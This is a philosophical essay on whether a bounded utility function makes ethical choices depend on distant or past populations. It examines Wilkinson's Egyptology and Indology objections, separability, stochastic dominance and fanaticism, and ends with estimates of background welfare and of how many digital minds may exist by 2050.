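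In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson uses the name Separability for Outcomes for the claim that adding the same events to two outcomes never changes which is better. If only welfare matters, and it does not matter whose it is, this claim and a few other assumptions imply that the value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts.

Some respectable views reject the claim, including average utilitarianism and many forms of egalitarianism. These egalitarians care whether a new person would make the world more unequal, which depends on how everyone else is doing. Tarsney and colleagues argue that such dependence is not always objectionable. Their example is an egalitarian who cares about inequality only between people with some morally significant relationship, such as trading partners or members of one political community. This egalitarian might decide against creating someone whose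 life would be slightly good but much worse than their neighbours' lives. People can disagree about that verdict, but the neighbours' welfare is not irrelevant to it in the way that ancient Egyptians' welfare is.

The egalitarian example offers limited help to a defender of bounds. It shows that the welfare of people a choice does not affect can matter if some relationship makes it matter. Under Bounded Expected Totalism, their welfare matters without any such relationship, because W includes every life anywhere. Pointing out that average utilitarianism has the same problem does not help much either, since many philosophers reject average utilitarianism partly for that reason.

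A better reply for the defender is that Bounded Expected Totalism satisfies Separability for Outcomes, because no background population changes how it ranks sure outcomes. On this view, no discovery about ancient Egypt could show that it would be bad to create a happy child who affects nobody else. McMahan's original objection therefore does not apply, and the critic must rely on the claim about gambles.

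### Does the principle extend to gambles?

Wilkinson calls a simple version of that claim Background Independence. Under this principle, if one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when we add the same fixed amount of value to every possible outcome of both. The running formula violates this principle, since a large enough background reversed the society's ranking of the sure plan and the 5% chance of digital minds. Wilkinson considers this a severe form of the Egyptology problem, because which option is better depends on what actually happened long ago.

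The case for the principle is that the choice makes the same difference whatever the background population is. The sure plan adds 10<sup>11</sup> good lives, and the gamble adds either 10<sup>14</sup> or none. If each life is equally valuable however many others exist, the distant lives seem to give the society no reason to choose differently.

A defender can reply that this follows from putting a ceiling on the whole world's utility, because how close the world is to the ceiling depends on everything in it, including things nobody can change. We accept something similar with money. Someone deciding whether to risk $10,000 on a new business sensibly considers their savings, even though the business cannot affect those savings. They prefer $20,000 to $10,000 however much they have saved, but their savings affect how large a risk is worth taking to get the $20,000. Similarly, the background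 population does not change the ranking of sure outcomes, only how much risk to accept.

The comparison is partly right, but savings protect the same person who might lose the bet. Good lives in another galaxy do nothing for the people here who lose out if a gamble fails. In Alice's case too, the bounded view made her give up a better prospect because of how strangers were doing. The defender therefore has to be cautious about the total for its own sake. An impartial planner could have that attitude, and might favour B over C because B raises the chance that the universe contains an enormous number of good lives, whereas C only adds to a universe that already has them. But B raises that chance by only one part in a trillion.

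The defender might also object that the A, B, C case is contrived, because C succeeds only when the distant lives exist, and most decisions have no such link with events in other galaxies. Nor can a critic simply insist that no background ever matters to any gamble. Russell has shown that, if betterness is transitive, this general claim contradicts stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of goodness and more likely to reach some.

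In response, Wilkinson defends a weaker principle that covers only backgrounds statistically independent of the options. Ancient Egypt meets this condition in almost any decision we face now, since the outcome of a present-day gamble is no evidence about life there. This weaker principle and stochastic dominance together imply fanaticism. A bounded view that respects stochastic dominance must therefore let even independent backgrounds affect some rankings, so its defenders cannot attribute the whole problem to contrived correlations. A ceiling that applied only to what we can affect might avoid the problem, though it would have some drawbacks.

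This leaves a disagreement about gambles. Someone who thinks that our reasons can come only from the difference a choice makes will find the dependence absurd, while someone who is cautious about how the whole world turns out should expect it.

### How much difference does the background make?

Critics disagree about how much dependence on the background is acceptable. Beckstead and Thomas allow that modest violations of separability might be acceptable, but object to the dramatic ones that timidity requires. Wilkinson finds it "rather absurd" for our judgements to be sensitive to beliefs about ancient Egypt at all. The running formula fails Wilkinson's standard, and whether it meets Beckstead and Thomas's more lenient one depends on how the background compares with K.

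Ancient Egypt itself would have almost no effect. Suppose that it contained 100 million good lives, that K is 10<sup>12</sup>, and that the rest of the universe is empty. Without the Egyptians, the society should choose the gamble over the sure plan if the gamble's chance of success is above 9.1818%. Including them lowers that threshold to 9.1810%, which is unlikely to change any real decision.

Distant galaxies could have a much larger effect because they could contain far more lives. Under the condition n / K ≥ p / q, if 10 × K good lives might exist elsewhere, B can be better than C even when C is ten times as likely to succeed, no matter how many lives C would create. In the original example, C is a trillion times as likely to succeed, so the distant population has to be at least a trillion times K for B to be better.

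A defender could therefore make the dependence as small as they like by choosing an enormous K. But a higher K gives less protection against fanaticism, as in the choice between bednets and hardware research. If K is low enough to prevent fanatical choices, a background population that might really exist can be large enough to change what the agent should do.

Uncertainty about the past can make the effects even stranger. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians have good evidence that life was wonderful in the past too, but cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible history. Suppose that, according to the official history, there were 10<sup>15</sup> good lives in the past, but there is a 1% chance that the conspiracy theory is true and the good and bad lives cancelled out. One policy gives a small benefit to all ten billion people alive, but only if the official history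 is true. Another gives the same benefit to two million people, but only if the conspiracy theory is true.

The first policy delivers almost 500,000 times as much welfare in expectation. But the marginal value of welfare is about a million times higher if the conspiracy theory is true, so the other policy has twice the expected utility. People adopt bounds to avoid fixating on unlikely possibilities, yet here the bound makes a 1% possibility about the distant past decisive. Beckstead and Thomas think that a modest benefit to everyone alive should carry a lot of weight despite the doubt.

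A defender can accept this verdict too. If the past really was so bad, the world has far less good in it than people believed, and a planner who is cautious about the total has reason to help most in that case. This reply is consistent, but it means denying ten billion people an almost certain benefit because of doubts about the lives of people who are already dead. Wilkinson also worries that a view that makes our choices depend on the remote past may give us little practical guidance, because we know very little about most of it.

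### The Indology objection

Wilkinson's further objection, the Indology objection, is aimed at people who reject fanaticism but try to keep Background Independence. Indology is the study of India's history and culture, and the example concerns the Indus Valley civilisation (3300 to 1300 BCE). Archaeologists know even less about it than about ancient Egypt.

Someone who rejects fanaticism thinks that, for some sure good v and some tiny probability ε, v is at least as good as an ε chance of any prize, however large. If they also accept Background Independence, they will think this whatever the value of the past turns out to be. Now suppose they have very wide uncertainty about the value of events in the ancient Indus Valley.

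The sure good raises total value to a given level only if the background falls short of that level by no more than v. The gamble does so if it pays off and the background falls short by almost any amount. When the background is uncertain enough and the prize is large enough, the gamble is more likely to do so at every level, so it is better by stochastic dominance. A Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very fat tails, is uncertain enough if its scale is at least v/ε. For one life against a one-in-a-trillion chance, that is a scale of at least a trillion lives.

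The agent must therefore prefer the gamble. But suppose that years of excavation could reveal exactly how much value there was in the Indus Valley. Whatever the answer, the agent would then again judge the gamble to be no better than the sure good. They know this before they start digging, yet they cannot adopt that judgement until they have finished. Wilkinson regards this as deeply irrational, and as more absurd than fanaticism.

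An agent who maximises the expectation of a utility function with both a ceiling and a floor cannot end up in this position. For such an agent, the expected utility of an option L is an average over the possible values b of the past:

EU(L, past unknown) = Σ Pr(b) × EU(L, past worth b)

If the sure good were at least as good as the gamble for every b, it would be at least as good on average. So when stochastic dominance favours the gamble, the gamble must be better for some values of b. In the running formula, these values represent pasts with enough welfare, or enough suffering, to put the world on a flatter part of the curve. The agent cannot predict that every discovery would change their mind, because some would confirm their choice.

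This escape depends on rejecting Background Independence, and Wilkinson notes that bounded expected utility theory is one view that can reject it. The agent avoids the Indology objection by accepting the more severe Egyptology objection, that the ranking can depend on what really happened as well as on what the agent believes.

The exponential function is different because it respects Background Independence. It still avoids the contradictory judgements that Wilkinson describes, but only because it does not rank the options. It has no lower bound, and any uncertainty wide enough for the gamble to be stochastically dominant also gives both options an expected utility of minus infinity. The theory then does not rank the gamble as better, although stochastic dominance requires it.

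Accepting Egyptology also gives the agent a reason to do the research, since the results could change which option is better. Suppose the society thinks the background is equally likely to be zero or 10<sup>15</sup> good lives. Without more information, it should choose the sure plan, but if it first learned that the background was 10<sup>15</sup>, it would switch to the gamble. Being able to switch raises its expected utility by about 2.2 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, so it should be willing to give up more than five million good lives to find out which is true.

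Beckstead anticipated this consequence and found it hard to accept. He argued that altruists who accept a cap would have good reason to spend significant time and effort finding out how large the universe is. In this case, five million people would lose their good lives so that the society could learn about beings whom nobody can help or harm. A committed defender of the cap will say that the information justifies the loss, because the society might otherwise choose the wrong plan. A defender who hesitates to accept the loss has a reason to doubt that the background should matter so much.

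## Do unbounded views avoid depending on distant events?

The Egyptology objection supports unbounded utility only if unbounded views depend less on distant events than bounded ones do. In ordinary cases, the simplest unbounded view does not depend on them at all. It ranks options by expected total welfare, and if an uncertain background Z accompanies an option X, then

E(X + Z) = E(X) + E(Z)

This holds even when X and Z are correlated, provided that both expectations are finite. E(Z) is the same whichever option we choose, so it doesn't affect any comparison. In Beckstead and Thomas's A, B, C case, the running formula favoured B by a factor of ten, but expected total welfare favours C by a factor of 10<sup>24</sup>.

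Removing the ceiling on utility is not enough to avoid depending on distant events. If utility is the square root of total welfare, it has no ceiling, but in an otherwise empty world four good lives for sure have a higher expected utility than a 30% chance of 25 (2 versus 1.5). If 10,000 good lives exist elsewhere, the 30% chance adds almost twice as much expected utility as the sure thing. Among continuous utility functions, only linear and exponential ones avoid such reversals, and an exponential function with a ceiling is fanatical about disasters. The serious rival to a bounded view is therefore expected total welfare, which is also fanatical and has trouble with distant events when a prospect has infinitely many possible outcomes.

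### How separability leads to fanaticism

Critics of bounded utility could ignore distant events by accepting what Wilkinson calls Separability for Options, the principle that adding the same background to two options never changes which is better, even if the background is uncertain. But Kosonen, drawing on Russell's work, shows that this principle and stochastic dominance together imply fanaticism, so critics who accept both cannot avoid being fanatics.

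In a version with small numbers, Safe gives one good life for certain. Risky gives 11 good lives with probability 10%, and otherwise none. Twin Earth is a distant planet that neither option affects. It has no inhabitants if Risky would pay off, and otherwise it is equally likely to have any number of good lives from one to ten.

| Good lives | 10% | 9% | 9% | … | 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | … | 1 |
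| Risky | 11 | 0 | 0 | … | 0 |
| Twin Earth | 0 | 1 | 2 | … | 10 |
| Safe + Twin Earth | 1 | 2 | 3 | … | 11 |
| Risky + Twin Earth | 11 | 1 | 2 | … | 10 |

Stochastic dominance depends only on how likely each total is, so we can rearrange the totals within a row. We split the 10% column into columns of 1% and 9% and then sort the totals in the 9% columns.

| Good lives | 1% | 9% | 9% | 9% | … | 9% |
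|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe + Twin Earth | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … | 11 |
| Risky + Twin Earth | 11 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … | 11 |

The rows now differ only in the first column, where Risky gives 11 lives and Safe gives one. Risky is therefore better than Safe by stochastic dominance when Twin Earth is in the background. Separability for Options then implies that Risky is also better without Twin Earth.

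The same construction works for any probability p and any prize of more than 1/p lives, if Twin Earth's possible populations cover a wide enough range. The hardware research has one chance in 10<sup>15</sup> of creating 10<sup>20</sup> digital minds, well above the required 10<sup>15</sup>. One unit in the tables can also stand for any amount of welfare, so the conclusion is full fanaticism.

A bounded view that respects stochastic dominance has to reject Separability for Options here, even though there are only finitely many possible outcomes. Let each unit in the tables be 10<sup>12</sup> good lives, and let K be 10<sup>12</sup>. Without Twin Earth in the background, Safe has a utility of 0.5 and Risky has an expected utility of 0.092. With Twin Earth in the background, Risky's expected utility is 0.004 higher than Safe's.

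### Why the full principle cannot be true

Russell showed that the two premises of this seemingly strong case for fanaticism contradict each other if only the number of good lives matters. His proof adapts earlier work by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, and uses the St Petersburg game with good lives as prizes: two with probability 1/2, four with probability 1/4, and so on without end.

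Wilkinson presents the contradiction using two options that depend on one further coin. Under H, the game takes place only if this coin lands heads, and under T, only if it lands tails. H and T give the same probabilities of the same outcomes, so they are equally good. Suppose that a distant galaxy already faces H, with the same coin and the same sequence of tosses.

| Coin | Probability | Lives under H | Lives under T | Lives under H + distant H | Lives under T + distant H |
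|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Heads | 1/8 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Heads | 1/16 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| Heads | … | … | 0 | … | … |
| Tails | 1/4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Tails | 1/8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Tails | 1/16 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Tails | … | 0 | … | 0 | … |

H and T are equally good, so Separability for Options implies that the combinations in the last two columns are equally good too. But we can again group together the cases in which a combination gives the same total.

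| Good lives | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H + distant H | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| T + distant H | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

T with the distant H has two lives where H with the distant H has none. The rows otherwise match, so T is now strictly better by stochastic dominance, which contradicts Separability for Options.

The contradiction disappears if the game has a last toss. Suppose it ends after ten tosses, with no prize if none of them wins. H with the distant H then includes a one in 2,048 chance of 2,048 lives, a larger prize than any in T with the distant H. That chance is worth one life in expectation, the same as the half chance of two lives in T with the distant H. The endless game has no largest prize to offset that half chance.

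Expected total welfare cannot rank these options, since they all have infinite expectations. If we supplement it with stochastic dominance, as seems reasonable, distant events start to matter. In an example from *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation* (Goodsell 2020), God tossed a coin until it landed tails, counted the tosses, and then pressed a red or a blue button at random. Ramesses II arranged for 2<sup>n</sup> Egyptian children to exist if God pressed blue, where n is the number of tosses. We must now choose whether the same 2<sup>n</sup> children will exist in our own time if God pressed red or if God pressed blue. If all these lives are good, choosing red is better, but only because Ramesses chose blue.

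Goodsell concludes that Parfit's Egyptology objection to average utilitarianism is "indecisive". That seems right if the objection assumes that research in Egyptology could never be relevant. But in Goodsell's case, Ramesses' choice of button matters because it determines whether our gamble hedges his or doubles it. Under average utilitarianism and the running formula, the number of Egyptians and how well they lived can matter by themselves.

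Goodsell's main target is Anteriority, the principle that two prospects are equally good if they look the same from the standpoint of every possible person's welfare. In the Ramesses case, our choice makes no difference to any possible person's chance of existing, yet one option is better. A related example involves only two people, Ann and Bob, who will both certainly exist. In both prospects, each of them faces a St Petersburg gamble, with a half chance of 2, a quarter chance of 4, and so on. In the first prospect, they always receive the same prize, so the possible totals are 4, 8, 16 and so on. In the second, exactly one of them always gets 2 and the other gets at least 4, so the possible totals are 6, 10, 18 and so on, with the same probabilities as in the first. The second prospect is therefore better overall, although it is better for neither of them. So unbounded views also have difficulty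 respecting what is good for each person, though not in finite cases like that of Alice and the strangers.

Russell describes a view that keeps Separability for Options in full. It adds together two bounded utility functions, one for what happens nearby and one for what happens far away. The utility of distant events is then a separate term that doesn't affect our choices, even if it depends on the same coin. But total welfare no longer determines how good a world is. If each region has its own running formula with K at 10<sup>12</sup>, and the distant region already contains 10<sup>15</sup> good lives, no number of further lives there could make up for losing the only billion good lives here. It would also matter morally where we drew the boundary between the regions.

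### Restricting separability

Someone who thinks total welfare is what matters needs a weaker principle. One candidate applies only when the options and the background have finitely many possible outcomes. This version excludes the St Petersburg game but still supports the Twin Earth argument, so it would restore the case for fanaticism.

Russell doubts that anyone can justify the restriction. The natural reason to accept the principle is that whatever is the same under both options doesn't affect which is better, and that reason applies equally to infinite prospects. If it fails for infinite prospects, we should be less confident of it in every case. Wilkinson shares this doubt and adds that the restricted principle would still let present choices depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St Petersburg game.

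Wilkinson's own weaker principle requires separability only when the background is probabilistically independent of both options. It avoids the contradiction between H and T, because the distant H depends on the same coin as they do. It also blocks the Twin Earth argument, because the planet in that argument is empty exactly when Risky succeeds.

To argue for fanaticism from the weaker principle, Wilkinson needs an independent background that can take the place of Twin Earth, such as the wide uncertainty about the Indus Valley in the Indology objection. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, supplies the mathematics. Suppose we compare a sure gain of v with a probability p of some much larger prize. For any total below the prize, the gamble is at least as likely as the sure gain to bring the world up to that total if

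Pr(the background falls short by at most v, given that it falls short) ≤ p

A Laplace distribution, whose tails decay exponentially, meets this condition if its scale is at least v/p. If the prize is larger than v/p, the gamble then also does better at the higher totals, so it stochastically dominates the sure gain. By Wilkinson's principle, the gamble must also be better without the background.

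The argument proves more than fanaticism, because for any two options with different expected values, some independent background makes the one with the higher expected value stochastically dominant. Wilkinson's principle and stochastic dominance therefore imply every verdict of expected value theory except some ties. They rule out even the mild risk aversion of the square root function, so someone who wants to reject bounds but keep some risk aversion cannot accept both principles.

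Tarsney instead proposes stochastic dominance as a general decision theory that captures most of what is plausible in expected value reasoning. Russell notes that this theory leaves many long shots neither better nor worse than safe options. It avoids outright fanaticism, but it violates Separability for Options, because an uncertain background can turn a gamble we may decline into one we must accept.

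### Can the independent version be justified?

Wilkinson considers four justifications for requiring separability only with independent backgrounds, and defends two of them. One is that full separability is inconsistent with stochastic dominance and transitivity, which are more compelling, so we should keep as much separability as they allow. This gives us a reason to weaken the principle, but it does not explain why we should restrict it to independent backgrounds in particular.

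Attitudes to risk seem to offer an explanation, but Wilkinson rejects it. Suppose that H* gives one life on heads and T* gives one life on tails. If the background is H*, choosing H* again produces two lives or none, while choosing T* guarantees one. It seems reasonable to care about this difference between doubling a bet and hedging it, which arises only when the background is correlated with the options. Wilkinson objects that the principle this intuition is meant to support leads almost all the way to risk neutrality. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between a coin toss for two lives and one life for sure, so the intuition cannot support the principle.

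Another attempt uses the Sure Thing Principle. In the form Wilkinson considers, if one option is at least as good as another given every possible answer to some question, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also strictly better given at least one answer, it is strictly better overall. Here the question is how the independent background turns out. Each answer adds a fixed amount to both options, so if fixed amounts never affect rankings, the background doesn't change the original ranking.

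This fails when there are infinitely many possible answers. Two independent St Petersburg games are equally good by stochastic dominance. But on a fanatical view, an unplayed game is better than any finite number of lives, so once we learn how many lives the first game produced, the second is better. This is true whatever the first game produced, so the Sure Thing Principle implies that the second was better all along. Nobody can therefore use the principle to defend fanaticism while keeping stochastic dominance.

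Wilkinson's preferred replacement applies only if, whatever answer we learn, we are still comparing the same two options, with both shifted in value by the same constant. Wilkinson argues that such a shift is irrelevant because it leaves the differences in value between outcomes unchanged, and betterness is more fundamental than absolute goodness. The replacement does not apply to the two St Petersburg games, because learning the result of the first changes what we are comparing.

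Someone who accepts a bound can agree with much of this. An expected utility maximiser with a bounded utility function satisfies the shifted version of the Sure Thing Principle, because an option that is better given every answer is also better on average. They deny, however, that a constant shift leaves the ranking unchanged. The repair therefore shows how an unbounded view can coherently ignore independent backgrounds, but it gives someone who already rejects Background Independence little new reason to accept it.

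### Negative Reflection

Wilkinson's Indology objection relied on a related principle, which Russell calls Negative Reflection. According to this principle, if gamble X would not be better than gamble Y whatever the answer to a question, then X is not better than Y before we know the answer.

Russell proves that Negative Reflection and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false. If fanaticism were true, we could construct a St Petersburg-style game by choosing each prize so large that its small chance alone is better than the previous prize for sure. The game would then be better than any prize it could produce. An independent second game with the same probabilities and slightly better prizes is better than the first by stochastic dominance. But once we learn the second game's result, we have a finite prize, which is worse than the unplayed first game. This is true of every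 possible result, so Negative Reflection implies that the second game was not better.

Kosonen shows how someone could exploit a fanatic who keeps stochastic dominance and gives up Negative Reflection. The fanatic holds a ticket for the slightly better game and knows that, once they see its result, they will gladly pay $100 to exchange their winnings for a ticket to the ordinary game. If someone offers beforehand to rule out that exchange for $50, the fanatic should pay, because they would rather keep the better ticket and lose $50 than end up with the worse one and lose $100. They have then paid $50 to keep a ticket they could have kept for free by refusing every offer. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) trace the problem to preferences that give an infinite gamble a value no outcome could have.

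So the Indology objection cannot establish fanaticism, because its premises are inconsistent. It is also much weaker as a comparison between fanaticism and bounded utility, because fanatics too can hold a preference that they know any discovery would overturn, whereas an agent whose utility is bounded above and below cannot.

Fanatics can accept a finite version of the Sure Thing Principle. Russell proves that if we combine it with stochastic dominance, Background Independence and some modest assumptions about comparing outcomes, we must be fanatical about either great goods or great disasters. The exponential function fits this result, since its ceiling prevents only fanaticism about great goods. Russell finds the situation unstable and doesn't think we should yet be confident in either side.

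### Which view depends less on the background?

Expected total welfare does better than the running formula in every case with finite expectations. In the table, "unchanged" means that adding the background never reverses a ranking.

| Background | Running formula | Expected total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Known number of lives | Can change | Unchanged |
| Finitely many possible outcomes | Can change | Unchanged, even if correlated |
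| Infinitely many outcomes, finite expectation | Can change | Unchanged, even if correlated |
| No finite expectation, independent | Can change | No ranking unless we extend the theory |
| No finite expectation, correlated | Can change | No ranking, and stochastic dominance forces some changes |

The table assumes that the options themselves have finite expectations, except in the last row, which includes H and T. Bounded views can therefore depend on the background in ordinary finite cases, while expected total welfare has trouble only with certain infinite prospects. This is an advantage of expected total welfare, but how much it matters depends on whether we ever face such prospects.

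Wilkinson thinks we may face prospects with infinitely many possible outcomes all the time. Even if we knew that the value of life in ancient Egypt lay between 0 and 1,000, it could take infinitely many values in between. This example causes no problem for expected total welfare, because any distribution within fixed limits has a finite expectation. The serious problem comes from distributions that give too much probability to extreme outcomes.

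Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the distant future may have such a distribution. In the model, life spreads into separate clusters, and the expansion of the universe eventually carries them too far apart for any disaster to travel between them. In a given period, each cluster is at least as likely to found another as to die out. The value of the future depends on how many years the clusters last in total and on whether an average year in them is good or bad.

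Wilkinson approximates the result with a distribution called the Aquila game, in which the probability density at value v is

p(v) = a / (b + |v|<sup>3/2</sup>)

where a and b are positive constants. Far from zero, a threshold 100 times higher is only about ten times less likely to be exceeded. Probability therefore falls more slowly than value grows, and the positive half of the expectation is infinite. The negative half is infinite too, so the expectation is undefined.

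Wilkinson argues that any probability above zero of facing the Aquila game leaves the overall expectation undefined, so the argument holds even though the model is speculative. Endless growth could be physically impossible, or some disaster could destroy every cluster at once, but Wilkinson replies that we cannot be certain of either. The expectation is undefined even if future lives are more likely to be good than bad, as long as both tails remain this heavy.

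If Wilkinson is right, expected total welfare cannot rank any of our real options without further principles. It does not even imply that saving a child is better than doing nothing when the distant future is equally uncertain either way. The running formula avoids this problem because every utility lies between −1 and 1, so every option has a finite expected utility. Wilkinson recognises that this kind of sensitivity to risk is one solution, but argues that a strong enough extension of expected value theory can also compare the options.

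Other work pursues similar extensions. *Decision theory unbound* (2024) aims to show that unbounded utility in ethics is compatible with a desirable decision theory. In *Symmetries of Value*, Goodsell (2025) investigates the principle that adding the same amount to every outcome leaves the ranking unchanged, even where expected utility is undefined. A theory that satisfies this principle lets us ignore any known number of Egyptians or aliens, however uncertain our own options are. But a gamble like Ramesses's, which has no limit on its prizes and depends on the same coin as ours, could still affect which option is better.

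## How much welfare exists elsewhere, and how much could digital minds add?

Under a bounded view, the right choice depends on welfare in the past and in distant galaxies only if there is a lot of it compared with K. Estimates of how many beings exist elsewhere vary enormously, as do estimates of how many digital minds there could be.

### Who belongs to the background?

Beings whose lives we cannot affect are always part of the background, but so are many others. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas describe a population by how many beings it has at each level of lifetime welfare, without recording who they are. If the options lead to populations X₁, X₂ and so on, the background Z has, at each welfare level w, the smallest number of beings that any option leads to:

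Z(w) = min { X₁(w), X₂(w), … }

The rest of an option's population is its foreground. For example, suppose a new road would change which animals are born in a forest.

| Lifetime welfare | Animals with the road | Animals without it | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 600 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.003 | 300 | 400 | 300 |

The road might change when every animal mates, so that no individual exists under both options. Even so, 800 of the 900 animals are in the background, and the choice is between 100 animals at the lower level and 100 at the higher one.

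The background can therefore include future beings whose identities depend on what we do. Tarsney and Thomas think that, for most choices, it includes most people alive now or in the near future, at least approximately. For example, spending $1 million on bednets rather than on preventing human extinction only slightly changes the number of people at each welfare level. Most choices also have little effect on how many wild animals live at each welfare level over the next century, so the background includes at least 10<sup>12</sup> mammals or 10<sup>14</sup> vertebrates as well.

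Under Bounded Expected Totalism, it doesn't matter exactly where we draw the line between background and foreground welfare, because utility depends only on their sum, W.

### Life on Earth so far

About 10<sup>11</sup> humans have ever been born. Animals are far more numerous, and Tarsney and Thomas estimate how many have lived by multiplying the number alive at a time by the share that die each year and by the number of years. For mammals since the extinction of the dinosaurs, this gives

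10<sup>11</sup> × 0.1 × (6.6 × 10<sup>7</sup>) = 6.6 × 10<sup>17</sup>

The estimates for wild mammals are deliberately low. There are at least 10<sup>11</sup> wild mammals today, and there were probably more before humans took over much of their habitat. A death rate of 0.1 per year corresponds to a life expectancy of about ten years, but most wild animals die much younger. The same method gives 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> vertebrates over the last 500 million years, most of them fish. Invertebrates would add more if they have welfare.

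Some philosophers would count a mouse for less than a human. Shelly Kagan has suggested a weight of one fiftieth, which lowers the estimate to about 10<sup>16</sup> if we treat mice as typical mammals. Weighting mammals by lifespan and by the number of neurons in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, lowers it much further. Since 10<sup>11</sup> mammals have been alive at any one time for 66 million years, they have lived 6.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> years in total, equivalent to 6.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> human lives of 100 years. The death rate doesn't affect this figure, because it counts years rather than animals. Humans have about 2,875 times as many cortical neurons as mice, and dividing by that number gives 2.3 × 10<sup>13</sup>, which Tarsney and Thomas round to 10<sup>13</sup>.

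They object that such weights seem to conflict with impartiality. This objection is serious for views that count beings, such as average utilitarianism, but less so for views that add up welfare. If a mouse's life can contain only a tiny fraction of the welfare in a good human life, then recording that fraction in W gives the mouse's welfare the same importance as a human's. The harder question is whether neuron counts indicate how much welfare an animal can have.

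### Why the number of beings is not enough

A bound saturates when total welfare is far above K, regardless of how many beings contribute to it. A huge population with average welfare close to zero barely changes the total.

Tarsney and Thomas consider two hypotheses about the background population. The first is that it consists mainly of small animals, here or on other planets. Most of them have short lives and many die in infancy, so their average welfare is probably close to zero. If welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering, the average could well be negative.

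When K is 10<sup>12</sup>, tiny differences in that average matter a great deal. The table shows what the 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> vertebrates would contribute if no other beings had ever existed.

| Average welfare, in good human lives | Total welfare | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> | Above 0.999 |
| One millionth | 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 0.998 |
| One billionth | 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 0.33 |
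| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Minus one billionth | −5 × 10<sup>11</sup> | −0.33 |
| Minus one millionth | −5 × 10<sup>14</sup> | −0.998 |

If a typical fish has a life one millionth as good as a good human life, the world's utility is already close to its upper bound, but if the fish's life is bad by the same amount, the world's utility is close to its lower bound. Nobody can measure animal welfare anywhere near that precisely, so we may not know which bound the world is near.

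The second hypothesis is that most of the background belongs to advanced alien civilisations, which might have spread through space and grown to astronomical sizes. Tarsney and Thomas think that average welfare in this case could be anything from very low to very high. Such populations would be so large that their total welfare would far outweigh that of Earth's animals, unless their average welfare were also extremely close to zero.

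### How much of the universe is beyond our reach?

The case for a vast background of aliens starts from the size of the universe. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) distinguishes the part we can observe from the part we can affect. In the standard cosmological model, the expansion of space keeps accelerating, so a signal that leaves Earth today can only ever reach places that are now within 16.5 billion light years. We can observe regions that are now up to 46.4 billion light years away, because their light set off when they were much closer.

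The affectable region therefore has about (16.5 / 46.4)³, or 4.5%, of the volume of the observable one. It contains about 20 billion of the observable region's 400 billion galaxies. Ord warns that these limits may not hold if the standard model is wrong and the expansion does not keep accelerating. We might then be able to reach more distant beings, but those who had already lived would still be part of the background.

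The whole universe is larger still. If space curves back on itself like the surface of a sphere, it has a finite volume, and the flatter the part we can see, the larger that volume must be. Tarsney and Thomas infer from the lack of detectable curvature that the universe is at least 7.7 times as large as the observable part, and therefore at least 154 times as large as the part we can reach.

Their figure is probably too low. They cite *Applications of Bayesian model averaging to the curvature and size of the Universe* (Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk, 2011), which concludes with 99% confidence that the universe contains more than 251 "Hubble spheres". This term often refers to a region smaller than the observable universe, but the paper defines its count using the particle horizon, the edge of the observable universe. On that definition, the whole universe is at least 5,000 times as large as the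 part we can reach.

The universe could be infinite. Vardanyan and colleagues assign a probability of 46% or 99% to perfectly flat models, in which space goes on forever, depending on what they assume about curvature before looking at the data. Observation may never settle whether the universe is infinite. *How Many Universes Do There Need To Be?* concludes that if space keeps looking flat, the most we could ever establish is that there are at least 100,000 regions the size of the observable universe. Nautilus' *Could the Universe Be Finite?* treats an infinite universe as a reasonable default because there is no evidence that space has an edge or closes on itself.

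The running formula works only if the universe, or at least the amount of welfare in it, is finite. If there are infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, W has no definite value. Tarsney and Thomas likewise define their populations as finite, although they regard an infinite universe as a very real possibility.

If life arises independently in many places, at least 99% of it should be beyond our reach. If there are many spacefaring civilisations spread evenly through space, there should be at least 153 outside the region we can reach for each one inside it. The background would then be far larger than anything our descendants could add, even if they filled every galaxy they could reach. But a large universe need not contain many beings. If life like ours is so rare that it arose only once, all the other galaxies are empty and the background is just Earth's past. Tarsney and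 Thomas are much less confident about alien civilisations than about their estimate for mammals.

### How many digital minds could there be by 2050?

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) forecasts the number of digital minds up to 2050. A system counts as a digital mind if it has enough of five traits: stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to act in an open-ended environment, the ability to learn and develop, and general intelligence. These traits are easier to observe than welfare, but some systems that have enough of them to count might feel nothing.

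In one of two methods, Shiller lists possible uses of such systems, including virtual friends, tutors, office workers and characters in simulated worlds. Shiller then estimates when the first workable products for each use will appear and how many people will adopt them, and adds up the results.

| Year | Median | Mean | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
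| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 42.5 billion |
| 2050 | 1.34 billion | 12.1 billion | 91 billion |

The mean is much higher than the median because of unlikely scenarios with very large numbers of AI workers, researchers or simulated people. Demand for digital friends and tutors depends on the number of humans, but research could use as many digital minds as the hardware can run. The high estimate assumes that every use reaches the top of its range at once.

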